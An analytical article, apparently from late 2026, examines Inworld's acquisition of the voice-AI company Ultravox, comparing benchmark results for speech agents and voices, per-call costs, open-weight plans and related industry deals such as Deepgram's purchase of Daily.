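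The test also has limits that Daily acknowledged. The user turns follow a fixed script, so the user never clears up a misunderstanding as a real caller would. Every system gets the same prompt, although developers normally adapt prompts to each model. Results also vary from run to run. The 300 turns are 30 turns repeated ten times, so a system can fail up to ten times on one awkward question.

### How long Ultravox took to respond

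To measure delay, Daily recorded the user and the agent on separate audio tracks and timed the gap between the end of the user's speech and the start of the agent's. This figure covers every step from turn detection to voice output. The software that marks the start and end of speech is accurate to about 30 milliseconds, and the three systems differ by far more than that.

Ultravox reported a "median response latency" of 0.864 seconds, but this figure covers only turns without a tool call. When the agent used a tool, Ultravox took 2.406 seconds on average, slightly longer than GPT Realtime. The longer figure applies in the example of the customer who asks about an order, because the agent has to query the shop's system.

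Ultravox's lead in speed is less certain than its lead in accuracy. It had the highest pass rate in both versions of the test, but it was faster than GPT Realtime only in the January version. In the earlier results, from around December 2025, Ultravox took a median of 1.684 seconds on turns without tool calls and GPT Realtime took 1.028. Both versions measured the delay from recordings, but the later one added a short beep before each response to check that the audio tracks lined up. kwindla doesn't explain why the order changed. Ultravox may have made its service faster, or Daily may have corrected a measurement problem.

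### Callers who hesitate or change their minds

A second outside test produced almost the opposite result. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 100 recordings of people making requests in ordinary rooms, mostly with built-in microphones. The 12 speakers, some of them non-native speakers of English, paused, said "um", abandoned sentences and corrected themselves. For example, a speaker might ask for a flight to New York and then change the destination to Boston, and the agent has to book the flight to Boston.

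The agents used simulated tools for travel, finance, housing and online shopping. To complete a task, an agent had to call exactly the expected tools and get every detail right.

| System | Tasks completed | Spoke before the caller finished | Time to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 13.5% | 6.89 s |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 19.2% | 4.25 s |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 14.1% | 7.26 s |
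| Cascaded pipeline | 45% | 33.0% | 10.12 s |
| Grok | 43% | 25.5% | 6.65 s |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 41% | 47.9% | 8.40 s |

With only 100 recordings, the small differences between Ultravox, Grok and the cascaded pipeline could be due to chance. Ultravox's 19-point deficit to OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 is less likely to be due to chance. When kwindla tested the same OpenAI model after January in the 30-turn conversations, it scored 93.3%, below Ultravox's 97.7%. The recordings had messier speech than those conversations, and their tasks required exact details.

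Ultravox chose tools about as well as Grok and the cascaded pipeline, but it had the lowest score for the details it passed to those tools, such as dates and account numbers. One possible reason is that in 23.2% of cases it called a tool before the caller had finished, so it may sometimes have lacked the last detail or a correction.

Ultravox also often spoke before it had an answer. Lin and colleagues found that 88% of its responses contained a filler sentence, such as a promise to check, before the useful information, and Ultravox usually said this sentence before it called the tool. The caller heard a voice after 3.88 seconds but waited 8.40 seconds for the answer. Filler can make a wait feel shorter, but not if it interrupts the caller.

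These interruptions are consistent with UltraVAD's errors on unfinished turns in Ultravox's own test. However, Lin and colleagues connected all six systems through LiveKit's software, and different settings might have made Ultravox wait longer before responding. Their test covers single requests, while Daily's covers long conversations. Their result is probably more relevant to a business whose callers hesitate over order numbers.

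The cascaded pipeline completed 17.6% of tasks in which callers corrected themselves, compared with 35.3% for Ultravox. This offers some support for Ultravox's decision to avoid a transcript. But the pipeline used GPT-4o, an older language model, so transcription may not have caused its lower score.

### Logic puzzles and spoken questions

Ultravox also reported results on two tests of how well a model understands speech and reasons about it. On one of them, Big Bench Audio, v0.7 scored 91.8%, or 97% when Ultravox let it reason before answering.

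The test consists largely of reasoning problems read aloud. *Why speech-to-speech is the future for AI voice agents* (Koch, 2026) gives an example about five people. Osvaldo is a liar, and Phoebe says so. Candy vouches for Phoebe's honesty, Krista vouches for Candy's, and Delbert calls Krista a liar. Phoebe, Candy and Krista therefore tell the truth, and Delbert lies. To answer correctly, a model has to recognise the names, keep the claims in order and work through the logic.

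Callers rarely ask such questions. Koch acknowledged that Big Bench Audio has no tool calls, complex instructions, background noise or interruptions, and that each question stands alone. The 97% score is also less relevant to live calls because reasoning takes time, and Ultravox did not say how much longer v0.7 took to answer with reasoning turned on.

The project's page describes VoiceBench as nine datasets that vary the speaker, the surroundings and the content of the speech. According to Ultravox, v0.7 ranked first among speech models without reasoning, and with reasoning it also beat combinations of a transcription model and a language model. This is evidence that replacing the transcript with audio vectors did not badly damage the underlying language model's abilities. But VoiceBench accepts models that only write text, so a high score doesn't show that an agent responds quickly, waits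 for the caller to finish or speaks well.

Ultravox (2025) warned that single-question tests can mislead, because a model that always calls the right tool in such a test may fail when it needs the same tool in the middle of a long conversation.

### How Inworld's voices rank with listeners

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks text-to-speech models by listener votes. According to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, a listener hears two models read the same text, without knowing which is which, and chooses one. Most of the votes come from a paid panel, and the English panel consists of native speakers in the United States and Britain.

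The firm converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a listener prefers A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Inworld's Realtime TTS-1.5 Max ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* in spring 2026, with a rating of 1208. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS was second at 1204, and Inworld's older TTS-1 Max was fourth at 1165. The 43-point gap between the two Inworld models means that listeners comparing them would be expected to prefer the newer one about 56% of the time.

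By June, the preview version of TTS-2 ranked third on the leaderboard at 1212, behind Fun-Realtime-TTS at 1224 and Gemini at 1222. With a 12-point gap, the leader should win only about 51.7% of votes against TTS-2. These results put Inworld among the best voice suppliers in the first half of 2026 but don't show that it was clearly ahead.

Listeners judge isolated clips, so the ranking doesn't measure whether a voice suits the conversation or stays consistent through a long call. A pleasant voice can also win votes for an ordinary model, so Artificial Analysis runs a separate comparison in which every model copies the same recorded voices.

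### Why TTS-2 Flash is both a 20 and a 46 millisecond model

Cekura, another outside tester, measured speed and pronunciation. Inworld quoted the results in its post of 28 October 2026, which Releasebot reproduces. Cekura had each model read 104 sentences three times and ran the test from one cloud region in the eastern United States. Realtime TTS-2 Flash took a median of 46 milliseconds to produce audible sound, the shortest time among the 27 models that received the whole text in advance. Realtime TTS-2 correctly read 93.4% of difficult items, including codes, addresses and medical terms.

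The speed result is for Flash, and the accuracy result is for TTS-2. Inworld's post doesn't give Flash's accuracy or TTS-2's speed in the same test, so a developer can't assume that either model is both fast and accurate. An accuracy of 93.4% means about one error in every 15 difficult items, which could matter to a caller writing down a confirmation code. Cekura estimated accuracy from speech-to-text transcripts, and a transcription model can transcribe a correct reading wrongly or miss a subtle mistake.

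Inworld's own figure for Flash, 20 milliseconds, covers only the work on the company's server. Cekura timed from sending the sentence to the first audible sound, so its result includes network delay and any silence at the start of the audio. Inworld's figure is also the time within which 90% of requests finish, and the matching figure from Cekura is 73 milliseconds, not 46.

Silence at the start of the audio can make the listener wait much longer to hear speech. In an example from Artificial Analysis, the first piece of audio arrives after 100 milliseconds but begins with 250 milliseconds of silence, so the listener waits 350 milliseconds. A test that stopped timing when the first piece arrived would measure only 100 milliseconds.

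The main delay figures for the two companies' systems therefore measure quite different things:

| Result | Timing starts when | Timing stops when |
|---|---|---|
| TTS-2 Flash: 20 ms for 90% of requests | Inworld's server begins work on the text | The server produces audio |
| TTS-2 Flash: 46 ms median | Cekura sends the full sentence | Speech becomes audible |
| Ultravox v0.7: 0.864 s median | The user stops speaking | The agent starts speaking, without using a tool |
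| Ultravox v0.7: 8.40 s | The caller stops speaking | The agent gives the useful answer |

The Flash figures in this table cover only the voice step, so they don't show that Inworld's system is 19 times as fast as Ultravox's. Also, in a live call, the language model usually sends its text in pieces. Cekura tests word-by-word input separately, but Inworld did not quote a result for it.

### How Inworld's complete agent performed

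Inworld did much worse when people talked to its whole system. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, people talk live with unidentified agents to complete tasks such as booking a dental appointment or ordering takeaway, and choose the agent they prefer. In September 2026, Inworld's Realtime API ranked 19th of 21 systems, with a rating of 785, and completed 69.9% of tasks.

ElevenLabs' standard agent is also a cascaded pipeline and used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a rating of 937 and completed 90.5% of tasks. On those ratings, people should prefer it to Inworld's agent about 71% of the time. The language model alone can't explain this gap, which could come from the transcription, the voice, the turn-taking or how each service handles tools. ElevenLabs' agent had its tools registered in advance, while Inworld's received them at the start of each session.

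The result probably understates what Inworld could offer by December, because Artificial Analysis tested the service with the small version of TTS-1.5, not TTS-2, and Inworld released its turn-detection model, SAVA, only in November. Even so, the test shows that a company can have one of the best voices available and still sell an agent that people don't much like talking to, a problem that a ranking of voices doesn't measure. This gives Inworld a practical reason to want a team that has spent years on complete voice agents, although Ultravox's record on interruptions suggests the team hasn't solved every part of the problem.

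### How rivals had advanced by December 2026

The Ultravox scores are about a year old, and both rivals in its January table have newer models. OpenAI has since released GPT-Realtime-1.5, GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Realtime-2.1 and GPT-Live-1, and Google is now on Gemini 4 Live. Ultravox's January lead over GPT Realtime and Gemini Live is therefore no evidence that v0.7 would beat their current models.

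These early December results are from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. They include GPT Realtime, OpenAI's August 2025 model, for comparison.

| Model | Overall index | Big Bench Audio | Simulated support calls | Listener rating | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 | 90.1 | 99.5% | 82.8% | 1051 | 0.80 s |
| Phonic 1 | 88.9 | 98.9% | 79.9% | 1014 | 0.61 s |
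| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 1062 | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 4 Live | 84.7 | 98.3% | 75.0% | 949 | 0.39 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 83.3 | 90.1% | 74.5% | 984 | 1.34 s |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 68.6 | 83.3% | 30.4% | 968 | 0.98 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal reasoning) | 62.8 | 71.3% | 26.2% | 1078 | 0.96 s |

The simulated support calls come from a test called τ-Voice, which includes heavy accents and background noise. OpenAI's score rose from 30.4% with GPT Realtime to 74.5% with GPT-Live-1, although Artificial Analysis gave GPT-Live-1 extra instructions and used a slightly different simulated caller. Ultravox promoted v0.7 for this kind of work, but there is no τ-Voice score for Ultravox.

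Koch wrote in February that v0.7's 91.8% on Big Bench Audio was the highest score of any available speech model. In the December table, 17 entries score higher, and 11 also beat the 97% that v0.7 achieved with reasoning. Many models now score so close to 100% that the test hardly separates them.

People don't necessarily prefer the models that score best overall. Phonic 1.1 leads the index but ranks fifth in listener preference, and Phonic 1 is sixth. Listeners' favourite, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal reasoning, has one of the lower index scores. It also completed only about three-quarters of the tasks in live conversations, while Grok Voice 3.0 completed 94.8%. The developer of a companion app, where people talk for pleasure, might reasonably choose a different model from a business that needs every booking to be right.

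The index has changed, so its scores from different months are not comparable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it in June, the company weighted Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and a test of conversational timing equally. Riley (2026) reported in SiliconANGLE that by October the index also included listener votes, and that Grok Voice 3.0 ranked first with 86.9. By December the model's score was 85.5.

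Neither Ultravox nor Inworld appears in the December table, but their absence is not evidence of how well they would perform. Artificial Analysis introduced the index for "native" speech-to-speech models, a category that would exclude Inworld's cascaded Realtime API. Ultravox is harder to classify because its model takes in audio but needs another model to produce speech.

Cascaded pipelines have also caught up with Ultravox on the test it won. In August 2026, Pipecat's *Voice readiness* (2026) listed the text model Qwen3.8-27B at 98.2% in the same 30-turn conversations, with a median of 649 milliseconds to the first token of its answer. Pipecat estimates that the rest of a well-built pipeline adds about 500 milliseconds. The total of roughly 1.15 seconds is about 0.3 seconds slower than Ultravox's January result but within the 1.5 seconds that Daily considers acceptable for natural conversation.

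This comparison slightly favours the text models, which read the user's words and so avoid transcription errors. Changes to the test may matter more, since Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rose from 76.9% in the earlier results to 98.0% in the later ones, even though the later scoring rule was stricter. Given changes that large, the half-point difference between Qwen and Ultravox is too small to show which is more accurate.

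In the same results, GLM-5, a newer relative of Ultravox's GLM 4.6 backbone, scored 99.7% as a text model, so a version of Ultravox built on it might make fewer mistakes in long conversations. But a stronger backbone would not by itself stop the agent from speaking before the caller has finished.

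## The commercial reasons for the deal and its results so far

Inworld had highly ranked voices but offered no model that takes in speech directly, so its Realtime API had to transcribe callers' speech first. Ultravox had such a model but relied on other companies for voices to speak its replies.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

The companies themselves gave only part of this explanation. Inworld called their technologies complementary and, in a 2 December timeline reproduced by Releasebot, gave the purpose as "for speech to speech". Neither company said that Inworld lacked a speech language model or that Ultravox's dependence on outside voices was a problem. Both points are inferences from what the companies sold.

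Inworld probably had other motives that it also did not state. Its poor ranking in live tests of complete agents gave it a reason to buy experience in building them. Ultravox also came with paying developers, whose calls could use Inworld's voices and hosting. This fits an argument Inworld made in June. *Cost is the wall in front of consumer AI*, its post explaining its price cuts, attributed almost the whole cost of a live session to language models, text-to-speech and speech-to-text. Inworld wanted to own as many of these layers as it could because it believed that the "integrated whole", rather than any single layer, would protect it from competitors.

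Ultravox's reasons for selling are harder to establish. Koch praised Inworld but did not explain why Ultravox needed an owner. A lack of money is one plausible reason. Mehta (2026), in *Why Deepgram's acquisition of Pipecat maker is a big deal*, wrote that a voice AI company with a good model usually grows either by letting the product attract customers by itself or by raising a lot of money and hiring sales staff and engineers in every market, as ElevenLabs did. With $17 million in announced funding, Ultravox could probably afford only the first.

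### What a ten-minute call costs

At Ultravox's price of $0.05 a minute, a ten-minute call costs the developer $0.50. Suppose the agent speaks for half of the call, at 900 characters a minute, or 4,500 characters in all. At Inworld's rate for large customers, $10 per million characters, the voice costs

4,500 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.045,

which is 9% of the price of the call. Inworld gives a rough figure of one cent per minute of audio at this rate, which leads to almost the same result.

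Inworld wrote in its June press release that TTS-2 "starts at" about $10. The longer post on prices, which also gives a rate for ElevenLabs, shows that only the largest customers pay that little.

| Rate per million characters | Who pays it | Voice cost for the call | Share of $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Inworld's enterprise customers | $0.045 | 9% |
| $12.50 | Inworld subscribers at $1,500 a month | $0.056 | 11% |
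| $15 | Inworld subscribers at $300 a month | $0.068 | 13.5% |
| $25 | Inworld customers without a subscription | $0.113 | 22.5% |
| About $100 | ElevenLabs customers at the standard rate, according to Inworld | $0.45 | 90% |

The $1,500 subscription covers about 120 million characters, enough for about 26,700 of these calls, so a platform of any size would have qualified for one of the lower rates. Inworld kept its price the same when it updated TTS-2 in October. Ultravox's *Pricing Plans* still listed $0.05 a minute in late November, plus $0.005 a minute for calls that arrive over SIP, the usual way to connect a phone system to an internet service.

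The combined company gains when a call moves from another supplier's voice to an Inworld voice, because it keeps money that Ultravox used to pay that supplier. If a call already used an Inworld voice before the sale, common ownership saves nothing in itself. Ultravox no longer has to pay the 4.5 cents, but Inworld no longer receives them, and the combined company still has to run the voice model, so the 9% is not the amount that Inworld saves by owning both companies.

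That gain could be substantial. According to its documentation on outside voices, Ultravox used ElevenLabs for most of its built-in voices as of May 2025, and its price of $0.50 a call has to cover them. Ultravox can't have paid close to the standard rate of $100 per million characters for long, since that would have left five cents a call for everything else. If it paid $50, replacing ElevenLabs with Inworld at $10 would save 18 cents a call, or 36% of the price. The $50 is only an illustration, and the standard rate comes from a competitor of ElevenLabs. Still, it is fairly clear that Inworld's largest saving would come from the calls that did not yet use its voices.

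Ultravox is also expensive compared with a cascaded pipeline built from Inworld's own parts. For the same ten-minute call, without volume discounts, transcription at $0.15 an hour costs 2.5 cents and the voice costs 11.3 cents. If the caller and agent have 30 exchanges and each sends the language model a 3,500-token prompt, the model processes 105,000 input tokens. On Gemma 4 26B, at $0.07 per million, that costs less than a cent, and the replies add almost nothing. The total is about 15 cents, under a third of Ultravox's price. A stronger language model would cost more, and this estimate excludes the phone connection and any other session charges. Even so, Ultravox has to be noticeably better than a cheap cascade to justify the difference, and some developers don't need the improvement.

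### Consumer apps and business callers

The price difference matters because the two companies mostly serve different customers. Inworld wrote on 2 December that consumer apps account for 99.5% of the tokens it serves. When Ultravox announced v0.7, it listed customer service and lead qualification (finding out whether a potential buyer is worth a salesperson's time) among the main business uses of its platform.

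A consumer app could hardly afford Ultravox at its current price of five cents a minute. A user who talked to the app for ten minutes a day would cost its developer $15 a month. According to Inworld, people who pay for such apps usually pay $5 to $20 a month, and only about 3% of users pay. Inworld says it wants to bring the cost down to a few cents per user per day.

Inworld has given business customers little encouragement in its public statements since the acquisition. On 14 October, two weeks after buying a platform for business calls, it wrote, "Consumer AI is all we do." In December, it distinguished between tasks people want to be done with and things they enjoy spending time on, and said it builds for the second group. Business calls such as one to a shop about a late parcel belong to the first group.

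The 99.5% figure somewhat exaggerates the mismatch because it counts tokens rather than revenue or minutes of speech. Consumer apps use many tokens because they resend a long conversation with every message. Inworld serves "trillions" of tokens a day, so even the remaining 0.5% comes to at least 10 billion. Inworld had also paid some attention to business callers. Its main example when it launched TTS-2 was a frustrated customer phoning a support line, and it has listed enterprise agents among its uses and Nvidia, NBCU and Logitech Streamlabs among its customers.

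A better argument for the deal is that the same technology can serve both markets, even if their customers don't overlap. A language tutor and a support line both need to understand speech over noise and to wait while someone searches for a word. Equal AI, the customer Inworld quoted in its announcement, has a use for both companies' work because its assistant is a consumer app that handles phone calls, which Ultravox built its platform to do. However, Equal AI is only one example, and Inworld selected it.

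Serving both consumer and enterprise customers may also have a small advantage. Inworld noted that consumer use continues through nights and weekends, while enterprise AI "keeps office hours". If so, the same processors could handle business calls by day and run companion apps in the evening. Inworld has not given this as a reason for the acquisition.

These replies are better reasons for buying Ultravox's model and team than for buying its platform. Inworld could put the model into consumer products, which would require making it much cheaper to run, and gradually lose interest in call centres. The deal is therefore riskier for Ultravox's existing customers than for Inworld.

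### Voices from Inworld's rivals

Many Ultravox customers use voices from Inworld's competitors. In late November, Ultravox's documentation still described ElevenLabs as its most commonly used voice provider and explained how to connect Cartesia, LMNT, Google and several others. Inworld now has a reason to favour its own voices, and developers who built agents around ElevenLabs voices may wonder how long Ultravox will support them properly.

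However, Inworld would gain little by removing these voices. Ultravox's listings distinguish between voices included in its price and voices for which the provider bills the developer directly. The pricing page lists no discount for developers who bring their own voices. If they pay the usual five cents a minute, Ultravox doesn't have to spend any of it on a voice, so these calls may be among its most profitable. Removing the option would also give some customers a reason to leave.

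Inworld's router already sells access to more than 220 language models from other companies without a markup, including several that compete with the models Inworld hosts itself. This is the best evidence that Inworld can run a platform open to rivals, though language models are a less sensitive case than voices, the product it is best known for.

Inworld could also favour its own voices without removing anyone else's. Its first improvement to Ultravox, made on the day of the announcement, applied only to Inworld voices. Giving them new features first, or making them the default for new agents, would gradually move customers to them while keeping Inworld's promise that nothing had changed for those using other voices.

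According to Ultravox's documentation, Inworld was at a disadvantage when developers connected their own accounts. ElevenLabs, Cartesia and LMNT had custom connections that send text to the voice model while the language model is still generating it. Inworld was in the "generic" group, for which Ultravox has to collect text before sending it. Ultravox says this makes replies slightly slower and can cause audible breaks between sentences. Part of the page clearly dates from 2025, so it may not describe the current connection, and Ultravox's built-in Inworld voices may work differently. If the description is still accurate, Inworld could easily improve the connection.

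### The future of the open-weight models

Developers who run Ultravox's model on their own machines got no promises. Ultravox had published weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, since its early versions, and in June 2026 it still described the model on its home page as open-weight. Inworld's posts on Releasebot's page since the announcement don't explain its plans for these weights.

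Copies that developers have already downloaded will keep working. The greater risk is that Inworld publishes no successor, which would leave developers with GLM 4.6 as better backbones appear. Each new backbone would need a new projector.

Outsiders could train that projector themselves, since Ultravox published its training code and used mostly public recordings. Its 70-billion-parameter version took about 150 hours on eight processors. At the $5 an hour for which Inworld rents out processors, that comes to

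8 × 150 × $5 = $6,000.

A backbone as large as GLM 4.6 would cost more, and the figure excludes failed attempts and the engineers' time. But a small company or a university laboratory could afford it. Ultravox's open model could therefore continue without Inworld's support if someone else were willing to maintain it.

Inworld has released only some of its own work. It published the training code for TTS-1 but kept the trained model private. In August 2026 it released a toolkit for testing voice models, and in November it released the weights of two models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. These models do the supporting jobs of noise removal and turn detection. Inworld continued to sell its main voice models only as a service.

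Inworld seems somewhat more likely to keep the next Ultravox model private than to release it openly, though this is a guess from its past choices and it could easily decide otherwise. The model would be closer to the products Inworld sells than to the tools it gives away, since competitors could host an open version and undercut Inworld. But v0.7 is already public, so keeping the next version private would protect only the improvements, and developers who experiment with an open model may become paying customers.

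### How Deepgram treated Pipecat

A month later, the buyer in another acquisition was much more specific about its plans. Deepgram (2026), a company best known for speech-to-text, announced on 29 October that it was acquiring Daily, which makes the Pipecat framework and designed the 30-turn test that Ultravox won in January. Like Inworld, Deepgram did not disclose the price, but it said that Pipecat would remain free under its existing BSD licence and that the companies were establishing an independent foundation for it.

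Dina (2026) reported in *'Keeping Pipecat open was fundamental'*, for The Next Web, that a steering committee including Deepgram's competitors will run the foundation. Daily's co-founder Kwindla Kramer becomes Deepgram's head of open source, and Deepgram will continue to sell and develop all of Daily's current products. Developers who depend on Pipecat therefore know its licence, who will govern it and which executive is responsible for it, whereas Inworld did not tell users of Ultravox's open-weight models any of these things.

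The comparison is a little unfair to Inworld because neutrality matters more for Pipecat than for Ultravox. Pipecat connects products from many companies, with over 200 integrations and almost 400 contributors. If Deepgram favoured its own models, competitors could take the code and continue developing it without Deepgram. Ultravox's weights come from one team's training runs. A foundation could maintain the code, but to produce a new version it would need money for processors and people who know how to train a model. Inworld therefore had less need of a foundation, but it could still have said whether it would publish the next model.

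Pipecat's foundation can protect the licence and give competitors a say, but Deepgram will employ the Daily team that does much of the work on Pipecat. If Deepgram later moved those engineers to its private products, the software would remain open but might develop more slowly.

Deepgram also took a different technical approach. With the Pipecat team, it developed the Real-Time Context Standard, a set of rules for passing information about sound between the parts of a cascaded pipeline. The speech-to-text model can flag that a caller whispered or that a word was unclear. Other fields hold instructions for how the language model should use this information and how the voice model's reply should sound. An agent could then ask a caller to repeat an unclear word, or answer a whisper quietly. Scott Stephenson, Deepgram's chief executive, told Mehta that developers think they must choose between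 a cascade they can control and a more expressive speech model, and that the standard would give them both control and expressiveness.

Inworld's own cascade already passed along a voice profile. If such labels work well, there is less reason to buy a model that processes speech directly. Inworld bought Ultravox anyway, which suggests that it expected the labels to be insufficient. Ultravox has not shown that its current model uses tone, so the purchase makes most sense if Inworld plans to train a successor that does.

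### Whether the market is consolidating

Some people in the industry saw these deals as signs of consolidation. Mehta quoted Hermes Frangoudis of Agora, which sells real-time communication infrastructure. Frangoudis was not surprised by the Deepgram deal and thought a company selling only speech-to-text could not last. Mehta pointed out that Deepgram had already released a text-to-speech model, but agreed that making models might not be enough in the long run.

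Other companies also made acquisitions in 2026. In June, DeepL (2026), known for machine translation, announced that it had taken on Mixhalo's team and technology to expand its voice business. In September, Superhuman bought the meeting notetaker Fathom, and LivePerson (2026), which sells conversational AI, announced that its stockholders had approved its acquisition by SoundHound AI. Automation Anywhere completed its purchase of Boost.ai in November. Dina (2026), in *'The AI agent wars are about to become the AI execution wars'*, described that deal as a way to combine conversational and voice AI with agents that finish tasks in other software.

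Most of these buyers were adding something they lacked, rather than consolidating the market by buying a company that sold the same kind of product. Automation Anywhere wanted to add voice to its agents, Deepgram wanted the framework and network around its models, and Inworld wanted Ultravox's speech understanding. SoundHound's purchase of LivePerson may be closer to consolidation, since both sell conversational AI to businesses.

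New and independent companies also kept raising money and doing well. *Smallest.ai gets $21 Million in Funding to Build Voice 4.0* (Smallest.ai, 2026) announced the company's funding round in July, and Phonic's models led Artificial Analysis' speech-to-speech index in December. Other companies built the missing parts themselves. Frangoudis noted that AssemblyAI had released text-to-speech and Rime had released voice-to-voice models. The year's deals support the view that voice companies want to sell a complete system. They don't show that the number of suppliers is falling, because that would require counting the companies that entered the market as well as those that left.

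### What had changed by December 2026

Inworld had promised to share more about its speech-to-speech work and improvements for Ultravox customers "in the coming weeks". Nine weeks later, none of its posts in Releasebot's collection had announced a new speech-to-speech model or a second improvement to Ultravox. The delay does not mean the work has failed, since nine weeks is a short time to combine two companies' models. But Inworld had promised only to share more, which it could have done without a finished product.

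Inworld also opened its hosting service and updated TTS-2 in October, then published SAVA and Voice Isolator on 18 November. Voice Isolator keeps laughs, breaths and sighs, which many noise filters remove along with the background noise. It has one version for recordings and another for live audio, which needs only 20 milliseconds of upcoming sound.

On Inworld's own test, where 0 is the unprocessed recording and 1 is the clean original, Voice Isolator's version for recordings scored 0.768 and its live version 0.718. The best of the other open-source models scored 0.695. Inworld keeps the test private, so outsiders cannot check these results. Voice Isolator preserves breaths and laughter, which should make it more useful to a model that processes sound directly than to one that processes a transcript, so it could suit a future version of Ultravox. But Inworld did not mention Ultravox when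 it announced the filter.

Inworld's long statement of 2 December mentions Ultravox in only one line of a timeline. Inworld reported that it was serving about 100 times as many tokens as in March, up from 25 times in mid-October, and 75 times as many live voice conversations a day. Ultravox's business customers can explain almost none of the growth in tokens, since 99.5% of the tokens went to consumer apps. Inworld did not say whether the count of voice conversations includes calls on Ultravox, so some of that increase could come from the acquisition.

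For Ultravox's customers, little had visibly changed apart from the Inworld voices. The price of a call in late November was five cents, the same as in June and in September 2024, when Ultravox lowered it. The $100 plan was also unchanged. Ultravox had not announced a successor to v0.7, and its website still offered the service under the Ultravox name.

The documentation shows one link between the products, though it may predate the sale. Ultravox says its agents can start "threads", background conversations with a model that can search a database or prepare an answer while the main conversation continues. Developers can now run these threads on Inworld models by supplying an Inworld key. At Ultravox's own rates of $2 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a thread that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 300 costs about 1.5 cents. Threads could help with slow tool calls,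 one of Ultravox's weaknesses. Because they run alongside the main conversation, however, their use of Inworld models is not evidence that the main Ultravox model has moved to Inworld's servers.

The companies had still not published how many of Ultravox's staff joined Inworld, who leads them or what Koch is doing now. This may be the most important missing information about a purchase meant to speed up research, because Inworld could already get Ultravox's published weights and code without buying the company.
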